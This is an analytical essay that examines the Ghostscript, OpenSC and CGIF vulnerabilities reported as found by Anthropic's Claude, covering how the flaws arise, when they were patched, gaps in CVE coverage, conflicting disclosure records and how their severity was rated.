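The complaint about analysis tools is understandable. A year earlier, Moryakov (2025), in *[PATCH] src*, had proposed removing a strcat call from musl, a C library for Linux. An analyzer had warned that the function was "unsafe", without giving any reason to think the string could be too long. Moryakov admitted it was unclear whether the warning was correct but preferred "to err on the side of caution". A project that keeps its strcat calls can expect more such patches.

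OpenSC's developers sometimes change harmless code to satisfy a tool. In April 2026 one of its maintainers, Jelen (2026), committed a change to "make coverity happy about bounds". Coverity, a static analysis service, had flagged a possible illegal memory access. Jelen explained that in the flagged case the program would only be filling zero bytes of memory, which should touch nothing. Because the program did not need that step, Jelen changed the code to skip it.

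At other times the developers have treated such warnings as useful. A set of commit notices posted by Mario H. (2025) includes a change by Jelen to prevent a memory overrun, with the message "Thanks coverity!" Coverity Scan's *OpenSC/OpenSC* (2026) shows that the service has checked the project since 2015 and had recorded 720 defects by 24 April 2026, of which 665 were fixed and 26 outstanding. The count of fixes does not separate real bugs from harmless code rewritten to silence a warning, so a change to OpenSC after a warning is weak evidence that the warning was right.

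Schwartz also infers more than the quoted person wrote. The writer expressed annoyance with analysis tools but did not say that this code was safe or mention Anthropic or AI. "A magnet to CVEs" could mean that strcat attracts baseless reports or that it tends to cause real vulnerabilities, as it had in OpenSC before. The writer may have believed both.

The maintainers do not seem to have said publicly whether they thought the strings could overflow. On 24 February 2026, nineteen days after Anthropic's post, Jelen announced a test version of the next release. The announcement covered new cryptographic features and the macOS installers but did not mention strcat or Anthropic. This omission means little, because the announcement was a short summary that referred readers to a separate file for the full list of changes.

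### An earlier overflow from string joining

OpenSC had a confirmed vulnerability of this kind in 2018. NIST's *CVE-2018-16418 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a buffer overflow in the function util_acl_to_str. The function turns a card's access control list (ACL), the rules for who may read or change something, into readable text. It joined the pieces of text without checking that they would fit in the buffer.

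An attacker could trigger this overflow with a specially made smart card, causing a crash or possibly something worse, which the entry doesn't specify. NIST scored the flaw 6.6 out of 10, or "medium". The score assumes that the attack requires physical access, since somebody has to put the card into a reader, but that a successful attack could seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability.

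The OpenSC developer Frank Morgner had already changed util_acl_to_str in May 2018. *File opensc-added-bounds-checking.patch of Package opensc.9053* (Morgner, 2018) describes a patch for a different problem, a missing bounds check in code that reads data from cards. The patch also altered a few lines in the file that contains util_acl_to_str. openSUSE's *opensc added bounds checking.patch*, a version of the patch for an older OpenSC release, shows that Morgner added strlcat and that the changed lines were inside that function. NIST's entry links to a different commit as the fix, so Morgner's patch may have been only part of the fix.

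The 2018 case makes Claude's finding more plausible. Text from a card could overflow a buffer in OpenSC, and the developers accepted this as a real flaw and fixed it with the same replacement, though they evidently did not replace every strcat call. But this does not prove that the calls Claude found were dangerous, because the strings there may have come from somewhere else or had a limit on their length.

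### Whether the strings could be long enough

The joined string overflows a 4,096-byte buffer if it has at least 4,096 characters, because the zero byte at the end also needs space. Whether it can get that long depends on where each piece comes from. A word written into OpenSC's own code has a fixed length, but text from a card, a settings file or the command line could be very long unless an earlier step in the program limits it.

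Anyone with the old source code could trace each piece of the string to its origin, find its maximum length and add up the lengths. If the total always stays below 4,096, there is no overflow, even if the code looks careless. If it can go higher, an overflow still requires that all the preconditions can hold at once. The most direct test is to run the old version with an address sanitizer on an input meant to cause the overflow.

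An attacker must also be able to supply the long text. In the 2018 case, the attacker could put it on a card. If the text can come only from an option the user types, as in the Cryptoflex tool, users could usually attack only themselves.

Carlini and colleagues published the lines of code and their conclusion that the code could overflow, but no crashing input or sanitizer output. Within days, a reader called Max commented on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) that the OpenSC analysis "seems invalid", or that it was at least "entirely unclear" from the snippet whether anyone could exploit the flaw.

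Max's second point is right. A few lines containing strcat and a buffer don't show how long the strings can get, because any limits may be in another function or file. But for the same reason, the snippet doesn't show that the finding is invalid.

A user called reverseics examined the code and wrote an analysis, which makes this response more substantial than Max's comment. In dangoodin's thread, reverseics summarised the result: the original code used "unsafe" functions, but "you can't exploit anything as far as I can tell". The user called this the "first" vulnerability in Anthropic's post, which would be Ghostscript, but the remark about unsafe functions fits OpenSC much better. Still, reverseics may have missed a way to exploit the flaw, and the user's wording allowed for that. An overflow can also be real even if nobody can use it for an attack.

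The patch does not settle the matter either, because replacing strcat is easy and sensible whether or not the strings can overflow. Carlini and colleagues listed the flaw among those "now patched by maintainers", which a reader could easily take to mean that the maintainers had confirmed it. If Schwartz is right about the motive for the patch, the maintainers did not believe the flaw was real. Their opinion would deserve some weight, since they know the code better than Anthropic or its critics do, but people who receive many false warnings can also dismiss a correct one.

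The overflow is probably real, because the team checked each finding. There is much less reason to think it was a high-severity vulnerability, because that also depends on who controls the strings, and Anthropic has published nothing about that.

Other OpenSC records are more informative. NIST's *CVE 2026 40510* (2026), on a different overflow, identifies the field on the card that causes it and the length required. Anthropic was also more open about the evidence for a later finding, CVE-2026-40528, which its *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* labels "not yet dynamically reproduced". With a similar line in the February post, readers would have known whether anyone had made the strcat calls overflow.

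## CGIF: a compression buffer that could be too small

Anthropic has published more about the cause of the CGIF flaw than about the OpenSC one. In a dashboard entry made public in July 2026, Anthropic gave the formula CGIF used to decide how much memory to reserve and identified the term missing from it. Anyone who knows how a GIF file stores pixels can check the formula by addition.

### How LZW shortens a list of pixels

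A GIF image has a palette of up to 256 colours, and each pixel is a number that refers to one of them. The encoder shortens the list of numbers with LZW, a compression method by Lempel, Ziv and Welch that replaces repeated sequences with single codes. The encoder builds a table of these sequences as it goes. CompuServe's *Graphics Interchange Format* (1990), the GIF standard, explains the steps using letters in place of pixels.

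Suppose there are four colours, A, B, C and D. The table starts with one entry for each, numbered 0 to 3. GIF reserves code 4 as the clear code, which empties the table, and code 5 as the end code, which marks the end of the image. The first new sequence therefore gets code 6. At each step the encoder finds the longest sequence in the table that matches the next letters, writes its code, and adds a new entry made of that sequence plus the letter after it. For ABABABA, it does the following:

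| Longest match | Code written | New table entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | AB, code 6 |
| B | 1 | BA, code 7 |
| AB | 6 | ABA, code 8 |
| ABA | 8 | none, as the letters have run out |

Four data codes now represent the seven letters. A decoder can rebuild the same table from the codes, so the file doesn't have to include it. Carlini and colleagues contrasted this approach with the more traditional LZ77 compressors, which describe a repeat by how far back it occurred and how long it is.

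LZW saves nothing if the input has no repeats. The letters ABCD, for example, take four data codes, one each. No lossless method can shrink every input, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so two different originals would have to compress to the same file.

The table can hold only 4,096 entries because GIF codes are limited to 12 bits. In an image with 256 colours, the colours and two reserved codes take up 258 entries, leaving 3,838 for new sequences. Each data code adds about one entry, so the table fills after roughly 3,800 data codes. Most encoders then write a clear code, reset the table and start adding sequences again.

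CompuServe's cover sheet says that an encoder may keep using a full table unchanged instead of resetting it. In 1990, though, the company asked developers to wait until at least January 1991 before doing this, because many existing decoders would have failed on the resulting files. Brumme's *flexiGIF*, which describes a tool for making GIFs smaller, says that almost all encoders reset the table when it has 4,096 entries, and a few do so slightly earlier.

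The standard also recommends starting each image with a clear code and requires the last code to be an end code. An encoder that does both and resets its table when full therefore writes an initial clear code, the data codes, another clear code for each reset, and an end code.

### The missing term

CGIF has to reserve a buffer for the codes, but the number of data codes depends on how well the image compresses. Its developers planned for the worst case, in which every pixel needs its own data code. They also allowed for the initial clear code and the end code, but they forgot the resets. If P is the number of pixels and N the number of resets, the two totals are:

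- Room reserved: 1 + P + 1 codes
- Room needed in the worst case: 1 + P + N + 1 codes

If a toy encoder resets its table after every five data codes and has to write 12 data codes for 12 pixels, CGIF's formula would reserve room for 14 codes. But the resets after the fifth and tenth data codes each add a clear code, so the encoder writes 16 codes. The last two go past the end of the buffer, which is on the heap, so this is a heap buffer overflow.

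Compression usually prevents the error from causing an overflow. If the toy encoder needs only nine data codes for the 12 pixels, it resets the table once and writes 12 codes in all, which fit. An overflow happens only if the resets outnumber the data codes that compression saves. In its entry, Anthropic attributes the overflow to pixel patterns that "force many dictionary resets", but by the formula in the same entry, many resets alone are not enough. Encoding a large photograph can fill the table dozens of times without an overflow, because the image also contains thousands of small repeats.

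The formula would have been correct for an encoder that never reset its table. The GIF standard allows such an encoder, but it also allows clear codes at any point, so an image can contain any number of them. Each developer has to work out the maximum from how their own encoder behaves.

### "Always smaller" in the February post

Carlini and colleagues explained the flaw differently in February. They wrote that CGIF assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original, which they called "normally a safe assumption". SC Media repeated that explanation, describing an edge case in which a compressed image could be larger than the uncompressed one.

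Taken literally, this does not match the formula. If CGIF had reserved room for only 12 codes in the toy example, any image that failed to compress would have overflowed the buffer even without a reset, because the initial clear code and the end code bring the total to 14. CGIF's developers had allowed for such images, but they wrongly assumed that the number of codes could never exceed the number of pixels by more than two.

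The compressed size also depends on the length of the codes, as well as their number. In a 256-colour image, each pixel number takes 8 bits, but each GIF code takes 9 to 12. An image with no repeats therefore gets larger when compressed, even if the table never fills. This is normal for LZW and harmless if the program has reserved enough memory.

Later in the February post, Carlini and colleagues describe the actual mechanism, in which LZW inserts a clear code when the table is full, which makes the output larger than the input. The two accounts therefore agree on the main point, the extra clear codes. The February version is simplified for general readers and makes the developers look more careless than they were.

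### The code change

Carlini and colleagues did not link to the CGIF patch, but the day after the announcement a user called samfundev linked to it, pull request 84 in the project's repository, in a forum thread started by lebovic (2026), *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*. Anthropic's dashboard later listed the same pull request as the advisory for the flaw. Malcolm wrote that the Ghostscript and OpenSC commits "appear" to be the right ones, but named commit 07052feb as the CGIF fix without that qualification. Both Malcolm and The Hacker News reported that the fix is in version 0.5.1.

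The entry identifies the missing N as the root cause of the error in LZW_GenerateStream, a function in `cgif_raw.c`. The natural fix is to reserve room for the resets too. Their exact number isn't known until the image is compressed, but CGIF can calculate the maximum beforehand by dividing the number of pixels by the number of data codes between resets and rounding down. In the toy example, 12 divided by 5 gives a maximum of two resets.

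Correcting the buffer would take very little extra memory. CGIF's developers advertise the library's speed with an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 256 colours. That image could need at most about 273 resets, so the corrected buffer would be about 0.03% larger. The developers had no need to leave the resets out to save time or memory, which suggests an oversight.

CVE-2026-4985, the CGIF vulnerability mentioned in the background section, is a separate flaw. OSV places it in a different function, cgif_addframe, where certain widths and heights cause an integer overflow (a calculated result too large for the space that holds it). It affects versions up to 0.5.2, so it was still present after the LZW fix.

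### Why full coverage could miss it

Carlini and colleagues used CGIF to argue that a language model can find errors that fuzzers tend to miss. They wrote that the flaw could remain undetected "even if CGIF had 100% line- and branch-coverage". Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that tests have run, and branch coverage is the share of its decisions that tests have taken each possible way, such as "the table is full" and "the table is not full".

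In the toy example with nine data codes, the encoder runs the lines that reset the table, and it encounters both a full table and one with room. A tester would see complete coverage of that part of the program but no error, because the codes fit in the buffer. With 12 data codes, the encoder runs the same lines and makes the same decisions more often, and the buffer overflows. The error depends on a total that builds up over the whole image, which neither line nor branch coverage measures.

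This also makes the flaw hard for a coverage-guided fuzzer to find. Once the fuzzer has an image that resets the table, an image that comes closer to overflowing the buffer may not reach any new code, so the fuzzer may discard it. Fuzzers also tend to favour small inputs, which run faster, and a 256-colour image of fewer than about 3,800 pixels cannot fill the table.

Choosing pixels at random would also be unlikely to trigger the flaw, because even random noise contains repeats. In a random 256-colour image, a rough calculation gives about 110 repeated pairs each time the table fills. Compression would therefore save about 110 data codes for every clear code added, leaving plenty of room in the buffer. Carlini and colleagues state that triggering the flaw requires "a conceptual understanding of the LZW algorithm". This is a little strong, since a fuzzer could find a suitable input by chance,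 but one that varies pixels blindly would be very unlikely to do so.

Fuzzing could have missed the flaw even with full coverage, but widely used fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer record more than coverage. They also keep rough counts of how often each piece of code runs, so they can distinguish one reset from several. This gives them slightly more guidance, but they still do not compare the resets with the codes saved. Carlini and colleagues looked up how often fuzzers had run the relevant line in OpenSC but gave no such figures for CGIF, so it is unclear how much of CGIF the existing fuzzers had covered or how long they had run.

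A programmer who knew the GIF standard could have found the CGIF flaw without a language model, by listing every kind of code the encoder writes and comparing the list with the formula. This requires careful reading and knowledge of what the program is meant to do, so a search for risky function names would not have been enough.

Of the three examples, CGIF therefore best supports Anthropic's claim that its model reasons about code. In lebovic's thread, the commenter tznoer mocked the search for strcat in OpenSC and thought the Ghostscript finding did "not look too difficult either", but did not mention CGIF.

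### Conflicts in Anthropic's records

Anthropic has given two different accounts of who found the flaw and how far it was tested. The accounts are almost certainly about the same flaw, because both describe clear codes overflowing CGIF's buffer, and the dashboard lists the same pull request that samfundev matched to the February post.

Carlini and colleagues presented the flaw as a finding of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic credits Claude Mythos Preview in the dashboard entry. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026, two months after the February post. Anthropic does not credit Mythos Preview with everything on the dashboard. In *ANT-2026-QPYFFTMS · osgeo/gdal*, an entry on a library for geographic data, it credits Claude Sonnet 4.6.

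The entry dates the discovery to 18 December 2025, seven weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Neither model was public then, so the date does not show which credit is correct. The post uses the CGIF finding as evidence of what Opus 4.6 in particular could do, but that evidence is weak until Anthropic corrects one of the accounts.

The accounts also differ on whether anyone had triggered the overflow. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were more surprised by how Claude validated the bug than by how it found it, because it produced a proof of concept that "proved the vulnerability was real". Anthropic's entry lists the discovery as "static analysis — not yet dynamically reproduced", meaning that nobody had yet confirmed the error by running the program. The entry includes no triggering input or sanitizer output, and Anthropic gives an email address for anyone who needs them.

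Anthropic's *ANT-2026-3CJT2BP4 · libjxl*, about an image library, contains the same wording, so Anthropic did not write it specially for CGIF. But Anthropic does not use this wording for every finding. The geographic-data entry describes running an input that made the program exit with an error, although no sanitizer report accompanied it.

This conflict weakens the evidence for the flaw less than it would for OpenSC, where Anthropic has not published the string lengths, because the published formula for CGIF is enough to show that the buffer was too small in the worst case. The conflict does cast doubt on the post's account of how the model validated its finding, which was the reason the team gave for including CGIF.

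Readers can verify part of the dashboard entry's history because Anthropic published a hash of the record on 8 May 2026 and released the record itself in July. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If a hash computed from the released record matches the one from May, the description, root cause and discovery date have not changed since then, though they could still be wrong. The fields for a reproduction and for the hash of a proof-of-concept file were already empty in May. The record has no field for the model, so the hash cannot show whether Anthropic was already crediting Mythos Preview then.

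## When the fixes were made, released and catalogued

On 5 February 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had patched all three flaws. No release of Ghostscript or OpenSC contained its fix yet, so installing the latest version of either program would not have protected users.

### What "patched" can mean

A fix usually starts as a commit to the project's source code. At that point, only people who build the program from its current code have the fix. Weeks or months later, the project publishes a numbered release with all the commits since the previous release. Most Linux users get the fix only when their distribution provides an updated package.

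A catalogue entry such as a CVE identifies which versions of the software have the flaw, so that people know to update. It doesn't change the software itself, and it can appear before the package containing the fix, long after it, or not at all.

The public dates for the three flaws are incomplete. In the table, "inferred" means that the release came out after the fix, but its announcement or notes do not mention the fix.

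| | Ghostscript | OpenSC | CGIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer | Unknown | Unknown | 19 January 2026 |
| Author of the commit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Date of the commit | Unknown; by 20 February 2026 | Unknown; by 20 February 2026 | Unknown; Anthropic dates the patch to 19 January 2026 |
| First release with the fix | 10.07.0, 16 March 2026 (inferred) | 0.27.0, date unknown (inferred); 0.27.1 followed on 31 March 2026 | 0.5.1, date unknown; by 20 February 2026 |
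| Distribution packages | Debian testing and unstable, 10.07.0 | Debian testing and unstable, 0.27.1; Fedora 43, 0.27.1 | Unknown |
| CVE | Unknown; developers applied for two unnamed CVEs with 10.07.0 | None known | None known |

### CGIF

CGIF has the most complete record, thanks to its entry on Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic sent the finding to the maintainer on 19 January 2026, 32 days after discovery, and the entry gives the same date for the patch. Such a fast fix suggests that the report included a patch, since Anthropic's researchers were writing patches by hand at that stage. The entry's wording, "Patch released", could refer to either the commit or version 0.5.1.

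Anthropic's entry lists the flaw as "reported to tracker" on 29 March and acknowledged by the maintainer on 8 May, more than three months after the patch. But Anthropic also created the record on 29 March and published its hash on 8 May. It probably added the finding to its system after the fix, in which case the May date may not show when the maintainer replied.

### Ghostscript and OpenSC

On 20 February, Malcolm told the oss-security mailing list that two of the three fixes were not in any release. The latest Ghostscript was 10.06.0, from September 2025, and the latest OpenSC was 0.26.1, from January 2025. So people who had installed every update still had both flaws two weeks after Anthropic publicly described them.

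The next Ghostscript release, 10.07.0, came out on 16 March, 39 days after Anthropic's post. Its release notes (Ghostscript, 2026) do not mention font handling or bug 709080, the private report cited in the commit. This is not surprising, because since version 9.55.0 the developers have published only highlights and referred readers to the code repository. They stopped publishing full lists of changes after one history file had grown to 8.1 megabytes.

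The fix is very probably in 10.07.0, since the commit was public by 20 February and the developers had little reason to leave it out. Even if they started the release from an older copy of the code, they would normally have added a finished security fix. Checking whether the repository's history for 10.07.0 includes commit 4e392a82 would settle this.

OpenSC's developers published two test versions of 0.27.0, on 24 February and 13 March. The next message on the project's announcement list, from Jelen (2026) on 31 March, announced version 0.27.1. The list has no announcement of version 0.27.0, but it must have come out between 13 and 31 March, because OpenSC's vulnerability records name it as the version with certain fixes.

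In the March 31 message, Jelen added a sentence that was not in the two earlier ones, saying that the developers had "fixed several potentially security relevant issues" and asking users to update. Jelen did not specify the issues. The strcat change is probably in the release, since its commit was public before the first test version, but it may not be one of the issues Jelen meant.

Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, had the new version soon afterwards. In *Bug 2453189*, Moroney (2026) reported a different OpenSC overflow to Fedora on 30 March. The bug was closed on 9 April, with version 0.27.1 as the fix. Jelen was responsible for handling the bug and could therefore work on both the OpenSC release and the Fedora package.

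### Whether the flaws later received CVEs

Malcolm found no CVE for any of the three flaws in February, and wondered whether the other findings lacked them too.

It is still unclear whether the Ghostscript flaw Claude found has a CVE number. In the notes for 10.07.0, under CVEs, the developers wrote "TBC (Two applied for)". One of the two could be for this flaw, but the notes describe neither. In the notes for the next release, 10.07.1, which came out on 7 May, Ghostscript (2026) mentions "a number of potential security issues" but gives no CVE numbers.

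In *GHSA-6q6w-ff4v-hgr5 Affecting ghostscript package, versions &lt;10.07.0-r0* (2026), Snyk also advises users of the Ghostscript package from Chainguard, a company that supplies prebuilt software, to upgrade to 10.07.0. The advisory has no CVE and does not describe the flaw, so it could refer to Claude's finding or any other problem that the release fixed.

None of OpenSC's recent CVEs seems to be for the strcat calls. A notice from the Linux distributor SUSE, reproduced by Mondoo, lists six, and none of the descriptions mentions joining strings. One of the six, CVE-2025-66215, resembles Claude's finding because it is also a buffer overflow fixed in 0.27.0. But NixOS's *OpenSC* places it in the code for Oberthur cards and links it to pull request 3436, whereas the strcat change was pull request 3554.

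The *dloebl/cgif* page on releasealert.dev lists a single CVE in CGIF's history, the integer overflow described earlier (CVE-2026-4985). OSV published it on 27 March.

### How a fix without a CVE gets missed

A security scanner compares the program versions on a machine with a list of known vulnerabilities, usually one based on CVEs. If a flaw has no CVE, the scanner may miss it, and an organisation that updates only after a warning can keep the vulnerable version for years.

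Exploiting CVE-2025-66215 requires physical access and a specially made card or USB device, and its severity score is only 3.8 out of 10. Yet OSV's *CVE-2025-66215* (2026) lists 16 related records from Linux distributors, eight of them from SUSE. No such record is known for the strcat flaw, which Anthropic counted as high-severity.

The CVE also prompts distributions to check their own packages. The Linux distribution NixOS has a tracker that suggests packages that might be affected, and a person then removes the wrong ones. For CVE-2025-66215, that person removed eleven packages, including OpenSCAD, a 3D modelling program whose name also begins with "OpenSC".

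Users may still receive a fix that has no CVE if their distribution adopts the whole new release. Fedora's update notice (2026) describes OpenSC 0.27.1 as a security update and lists several CVEs. Anyone who installed it because of those CVEs probably also got the strcat change.

Distributions built for stability often keep an old version of a program and copy selected fixes into it, which is called backporting. Debian's *CVE-2025-66215* lists OpenSC 0.26.1, the version released before the strcat change, in Debian's stable edition, trixie. Debian's developers could have backported the change, but only if they had noticed it among the ordinary commits and decided that it mattered. Red Hat Enterprise Linux also relies on backporting, and it is unknown whether its OpenSC package includes the change.

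A CVE does not guarantee a fix either. Debian classed CVE-2025-66215 as a "minor issue" and left trixie vulnerable to it. Debian's package tracker lists seven open security issues in trixie's OpenSC, all low-priority. An administrator who disagrees with that judgement can still find the seven issues there and act on them.

CVE-2026-4985 affects CGIF versions up to 0.5.2, so anyone who installs a later version because of that entry also gets the LZW fix from 0.5.1. Programs that include their own copy of CGIF, such as the prebuilt package for sharp, do not benefit until their developers rebuild them with the newer library.

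### Why nobody may have requested one

Malcolm suggested that the maintainers might not have agreed that the findings were significant. This is plausible for OpenSC but fits Ghostscript less well.

OpenSC's developers published an advisory and a separate wiki page for CVE-2025-66215, even though it scored only 3.8. They would probably have done something similar for the change to the strcat calls if they had believed it fixed a vulnerability. This supports Schwartz's view that they considered the change pointless.

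Ghostscript's developers kept bug 709080 private, as projects usually do when they think a report could help attackers. They also applied for two CVEs with the release that probably contains the fix. If either application was for this flaw, they took it seriously and its CVE number was only delayed.

The CGIF maintainer's view of the bug's severity is unknown, and the field for it in Anthropic's entry is blank. A project this small may have no routine for security notices, and a maintainer who receives a correct patch may merge it and do nothing more.

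Some maintainers also object to the formal process itself. Wellnhofer, the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, decided to treat security flaws as ordinary bugs. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, quotes Wellnhofer's view that "most of the secrecy around security issues is just theater" and that large companies use security "best practices" to make volunteers work for free. Michael Catanzaro, a contributor to the GNOME desktop, worried that attackers would exploit flaws handled this way.

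Wellnhofer mainly objected to secrecy, and a project can abandon secrecy and still request CVEs. But the complaint about unpaid work applies to CVEs too, because someone has to work out which versions are affected, write a description, and answer questions from distributions and companies. For a volunteer who has already fixed the bug, this is extra work that mostly benefits other people.

A person who finds a flaw can request a CVE, as the maintainers can. A later OpenSC finding from Anthropic received CVE-2026-40528. Anthropic says that Claude, the outside reviewer Trail of Bits and the maintainer all rated that flaw low. Trail of Bits also reported it to OpenSC, and this more formal procedure may explain why it received a CVE. It is still strange that a flaw everyone considered minor has a CVE, while two of the three that Anthropic chose as examples of high-severity findings apparently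 do not.

### An advisory with the wrong versions

The lack of CVEs also made it easier to confuse the new flaws with older ones. In an advisory, the security company Rescana correctly told readers to install CGIF 0.5.1 or later, but gave the wrong versions for Ghostscript (10.03.0 or later) and OpenSC (0.25.0 or later).

Rescana's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 Uncovers Critical Vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, OpenSC, and CGIF* correctly describes the Ghostscript flaw as a missing bounds check in font handling. But bracketed notes in the text wrongly identify it as CVE-2024-29510, the sandbox bypass from 2024. That older flaw is a format string injection in a printer driver called uniprint (the program treats text from an attacker as formatting instructions), so the notes dispute the correct description. They also change the version from 10.03.0 to 10.03.1, which is right for the 2024 flaw but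 wrong for Claude's finding.

The same confusion affects the advisory's claim about attacks. Rescana wrote that there were no confirmed reports of anyone exploiting the new flaws. A note disputes this too, because attackers had exploited CVE-2024-29510, but those attacks are not evidence that anyone has used the font-handling flaw.

For OpenSC, a note marks version 0.25.0 as verified. That version came out on 6 March 2024, and OpenSC's *Releases* (2024) lists two security fixes in it, one for a timing leak in decryption and one for a possible use-after-free in a driver. Neither fix involves strcat. The version number may come from an Ubuntu security notice in Rescana's list of references, since the advisory also names affected Ubuntu packages.

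A reader who followed this advice in February 2026 could have decided that a machine with Ghostscript 10.06.0 and OpenSC 0.26.1 was safe because both versions were newer than required, even though the machine still had both flaws. Rescana could have caught the mistake from its own account of the findings, because Claude was searching recent code, and a 2024 release could not contain the fix for a flaw still present in the latest version.

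## How severe the three flaws were

Carlini and colleagues called all 500 flaws high-severity but did not state their criteria. Of their three examples, only the CGIF flaw has a published rating, which is on Anthropic's dashboard. Each dashboard entry has fields for ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. In the CGIF entry, Claude's rating is "high" and the other two are blank. Claude assigns its rating when it first analyses a finding, before any outside review. Anthropic does not seem to have published an entry for the Ghostscript or OpenSC flaw.

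The dashboard's glossary defines severity only as "the assessor's rating of impact", on four levels from low to critical, and Anthropic names no scoring method. Garrity, who writes for the security company VulnCheck, objected in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that readers therefore can't tell what a rating was based on, or whether the three assessors used the same standard. Garrity added that Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude overestimated severity compared with outside reviewers. That is compatible with the 89% exact agreement that Anthropic reported for a later model in April, if most of the disagreements were overestimates.

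Human assessors also disagree about severity. VulDB's *Artifex Ghostscript up to 10.05.1 gdevpdtw.c pdf_write_cmap stack-based overflow* lists scores of 4.3, 5.5 and 6.3 for one earlier Ghostscript flaw. All three count as medium, but a two-point gap would often move a flaw into another category.

### The same bug on a server and on a desktop

A document that crashes a program on a laptop wastes a few minutes of one person's time. The crash is worse if a website uses the same program to convert uploads, because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to open the file and can upload it again whenever the converter restarts. If the flaw lets the attacker take control of the program, an attack on the server may expose many customers' files instead of one person's.

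CVSS scores reflect part of this difference. The table lists scores calculated with the version 3.1 formula for the four cases, assuming that the attack is easy, the attacker needs no account, and a crash makes the program completely unavailable.

| | The program crashes | The attacker takes control |
|---|---|---|
| A person opens the file on a desktop | 5.5 (medium) | 7.8 (high) |
| A server processes any uploaded file | 7.5 (high) | 9.8 (critical) |

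These scores show that a crash alone can be rated medium or high severity, depending on where the program runs. They are not official scores for any of the three flaws.

A public catalogue usually has to give each flaw one score for everybody. This base score "assumes the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments", according to the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, an association of security response teams that maintains the standard. An organisation can then adjust the score for its own circumstances, using what the accompanying *User Guide* (2019) calls environmental metrics. The guide also tells people scoring a flaw in a library to assume a reasonable worst-case use, since they often can't know which programs include it. This applies to CGIF, a library that runs only when another program calls it.

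The type of memory error is therefore a poor predictor of the severity rating. On Anthropic's dashboard, writes outside a buffer are rated low in one libvips finding, medium in several LibreOffice findings and critical in several findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program.

### What an attacker would have to control

To exploit the Ghostscript flaw, an attacker needs someone to process a document containing a specially made font. The faulty code converts fonts when Ghostscript writes a new PDF, so a service that turns uploads into PDFs is more exposed than a program that only displays pages. Claude's file caused a crash, and Anthropic has not said whether an attacker could control the memory corruption well enough to do more.

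The closest comparison is the "$Blend" overflow that a researcher reported to Ghostscript in January 2025. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-27830* (2025) lists it at 7.8, assuming that a user opens a malicious file on their own machine and that the attacker could then read data, change it and stop the program. Claude's February finding would also score 7.8 on those assumptions, but 5.5 if an assessor counted only the demonstrated crash. The security firm Trail of Bits rated six later Ghostscript overflows high, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* (2026). A high rating for Claude's finding would therefore not be unusual, though it would be based partly on damage that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

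The public account of the disputed OpenSC overflow doesn't say where the long text would come from. If it comes from a smart card, someone has to put that card into a reader. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that requires physical access scores at most 6.8 (medium), unless the damage extends beyond what the vulnerable program is responsible for. That score may understate the danger in an office where people log in with smart cards, because anyone who can reach a locked computer may be able to insert one.

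Anthropic has not described a way for the text to arrive over a network or in a file from a stranger, and such a route would make a high score easier to justify. For comparison, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2BX2DMM1 · opensc* (2026) reports that Claude and Trail of Bits both rated a later OpenSC overflow medium.

To exploit the CGIF flaw, an attacker has to influence the pixels that a program passes to the encoder. Anthropic gives the example of a service that accepts images and re-encodes them as GIFs. Anthropic's two accounts conflict on whether anyone triggered the heap overflow. Anthropic doesn't explain in either account what the extra codes would overwrite, or whether an attacker could do more than cause a crash.

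An attacker who uploads an image also may not fully control the pixels CGIF receives, because a website may first shrink the image and reduce it to 256 colours. The overflow requires an image that hardly compresses at all, so a service that leaves the pixels unchanged is more exposed. Someone who saves their own drawing as a GIF is in almost no danger, because no attacker chose the pixels. "High" is a defensible worst-case rating for CGIF, but it would be misleading for that user.

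### The argument over the label

Soon after the February post, the reporter Dan Goodin asked on Mastodon whether anyone had confirmed that the flaws were new and high-severity. The user gossithedog pointed out in reply that Anthropic had given no CVE numbers or links to the fixes, which made its claims hard to check.

Another user, rootwyrm, called the CGIF finding a "middling" vulnerability "that isn't", and accused Anthropic of taking credit for a Ghostscript flaw that developers had already fixed. As evidence, rootwyrm linked to CVE-2024-46956, a flaw catalogued in 2024. rootwyrm was probably mistaken, because the word "fonts" in that listing is part of a package name, and the fix that Malcolm matched to Claude's finding was not in any release in February 2026.

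People use severity labels loosely. For example, the older flaw was listed as "medium" with a score of 7.8, and Goodin replied that 7.8 is high.

Other readers objected that Anthropic had given too few examples. In the forum thread *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code*, one commenter suspected that the company had cherry-picked them. Another, Topfi, would have been more impressed by a reviewed paper that detailed five to ten cases and included the response of the code's developers. Schneier introduced the findings on his blog with "This is amazing", but a commenter there, Max, also complained that Anthropic had described only three flaws.

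The three flaws are 0.6% of the 500. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic did not pick them at random, but chose examples that they thought showed the advantages of language models over other tools. How cleverly a flaw was found doesn't determine how severe it is, so these three may be more or less severe than the rest. Their severity therefore can't support or refute a claim about all 500.

What an attacker can do with a missing bounds check doesn't depend on how hard it was to find, so some critics' complaint that the methods were too simple to be impressive has no bearing on severity. On Schneier's blog, Clive Robinson called the post a "puff / hype piece" because Claude had found new instances of known kinds of flaw. A commenter called Dave thought Ghostscript was so old and messy that any tool would find something in it, even a text search for a risky function. These are reasonable objections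 to the idea that Claude did something new.

Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, answered the sceptics in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on 8 February. He thought vulnerability research might be "THE MOST LLM-amenable software engineering problem" because flaws follow patterns and models can learn from a huge public record of them. The work is also largely a search, in which a researcher can run the program to test each guess and use the result to choose the next step.

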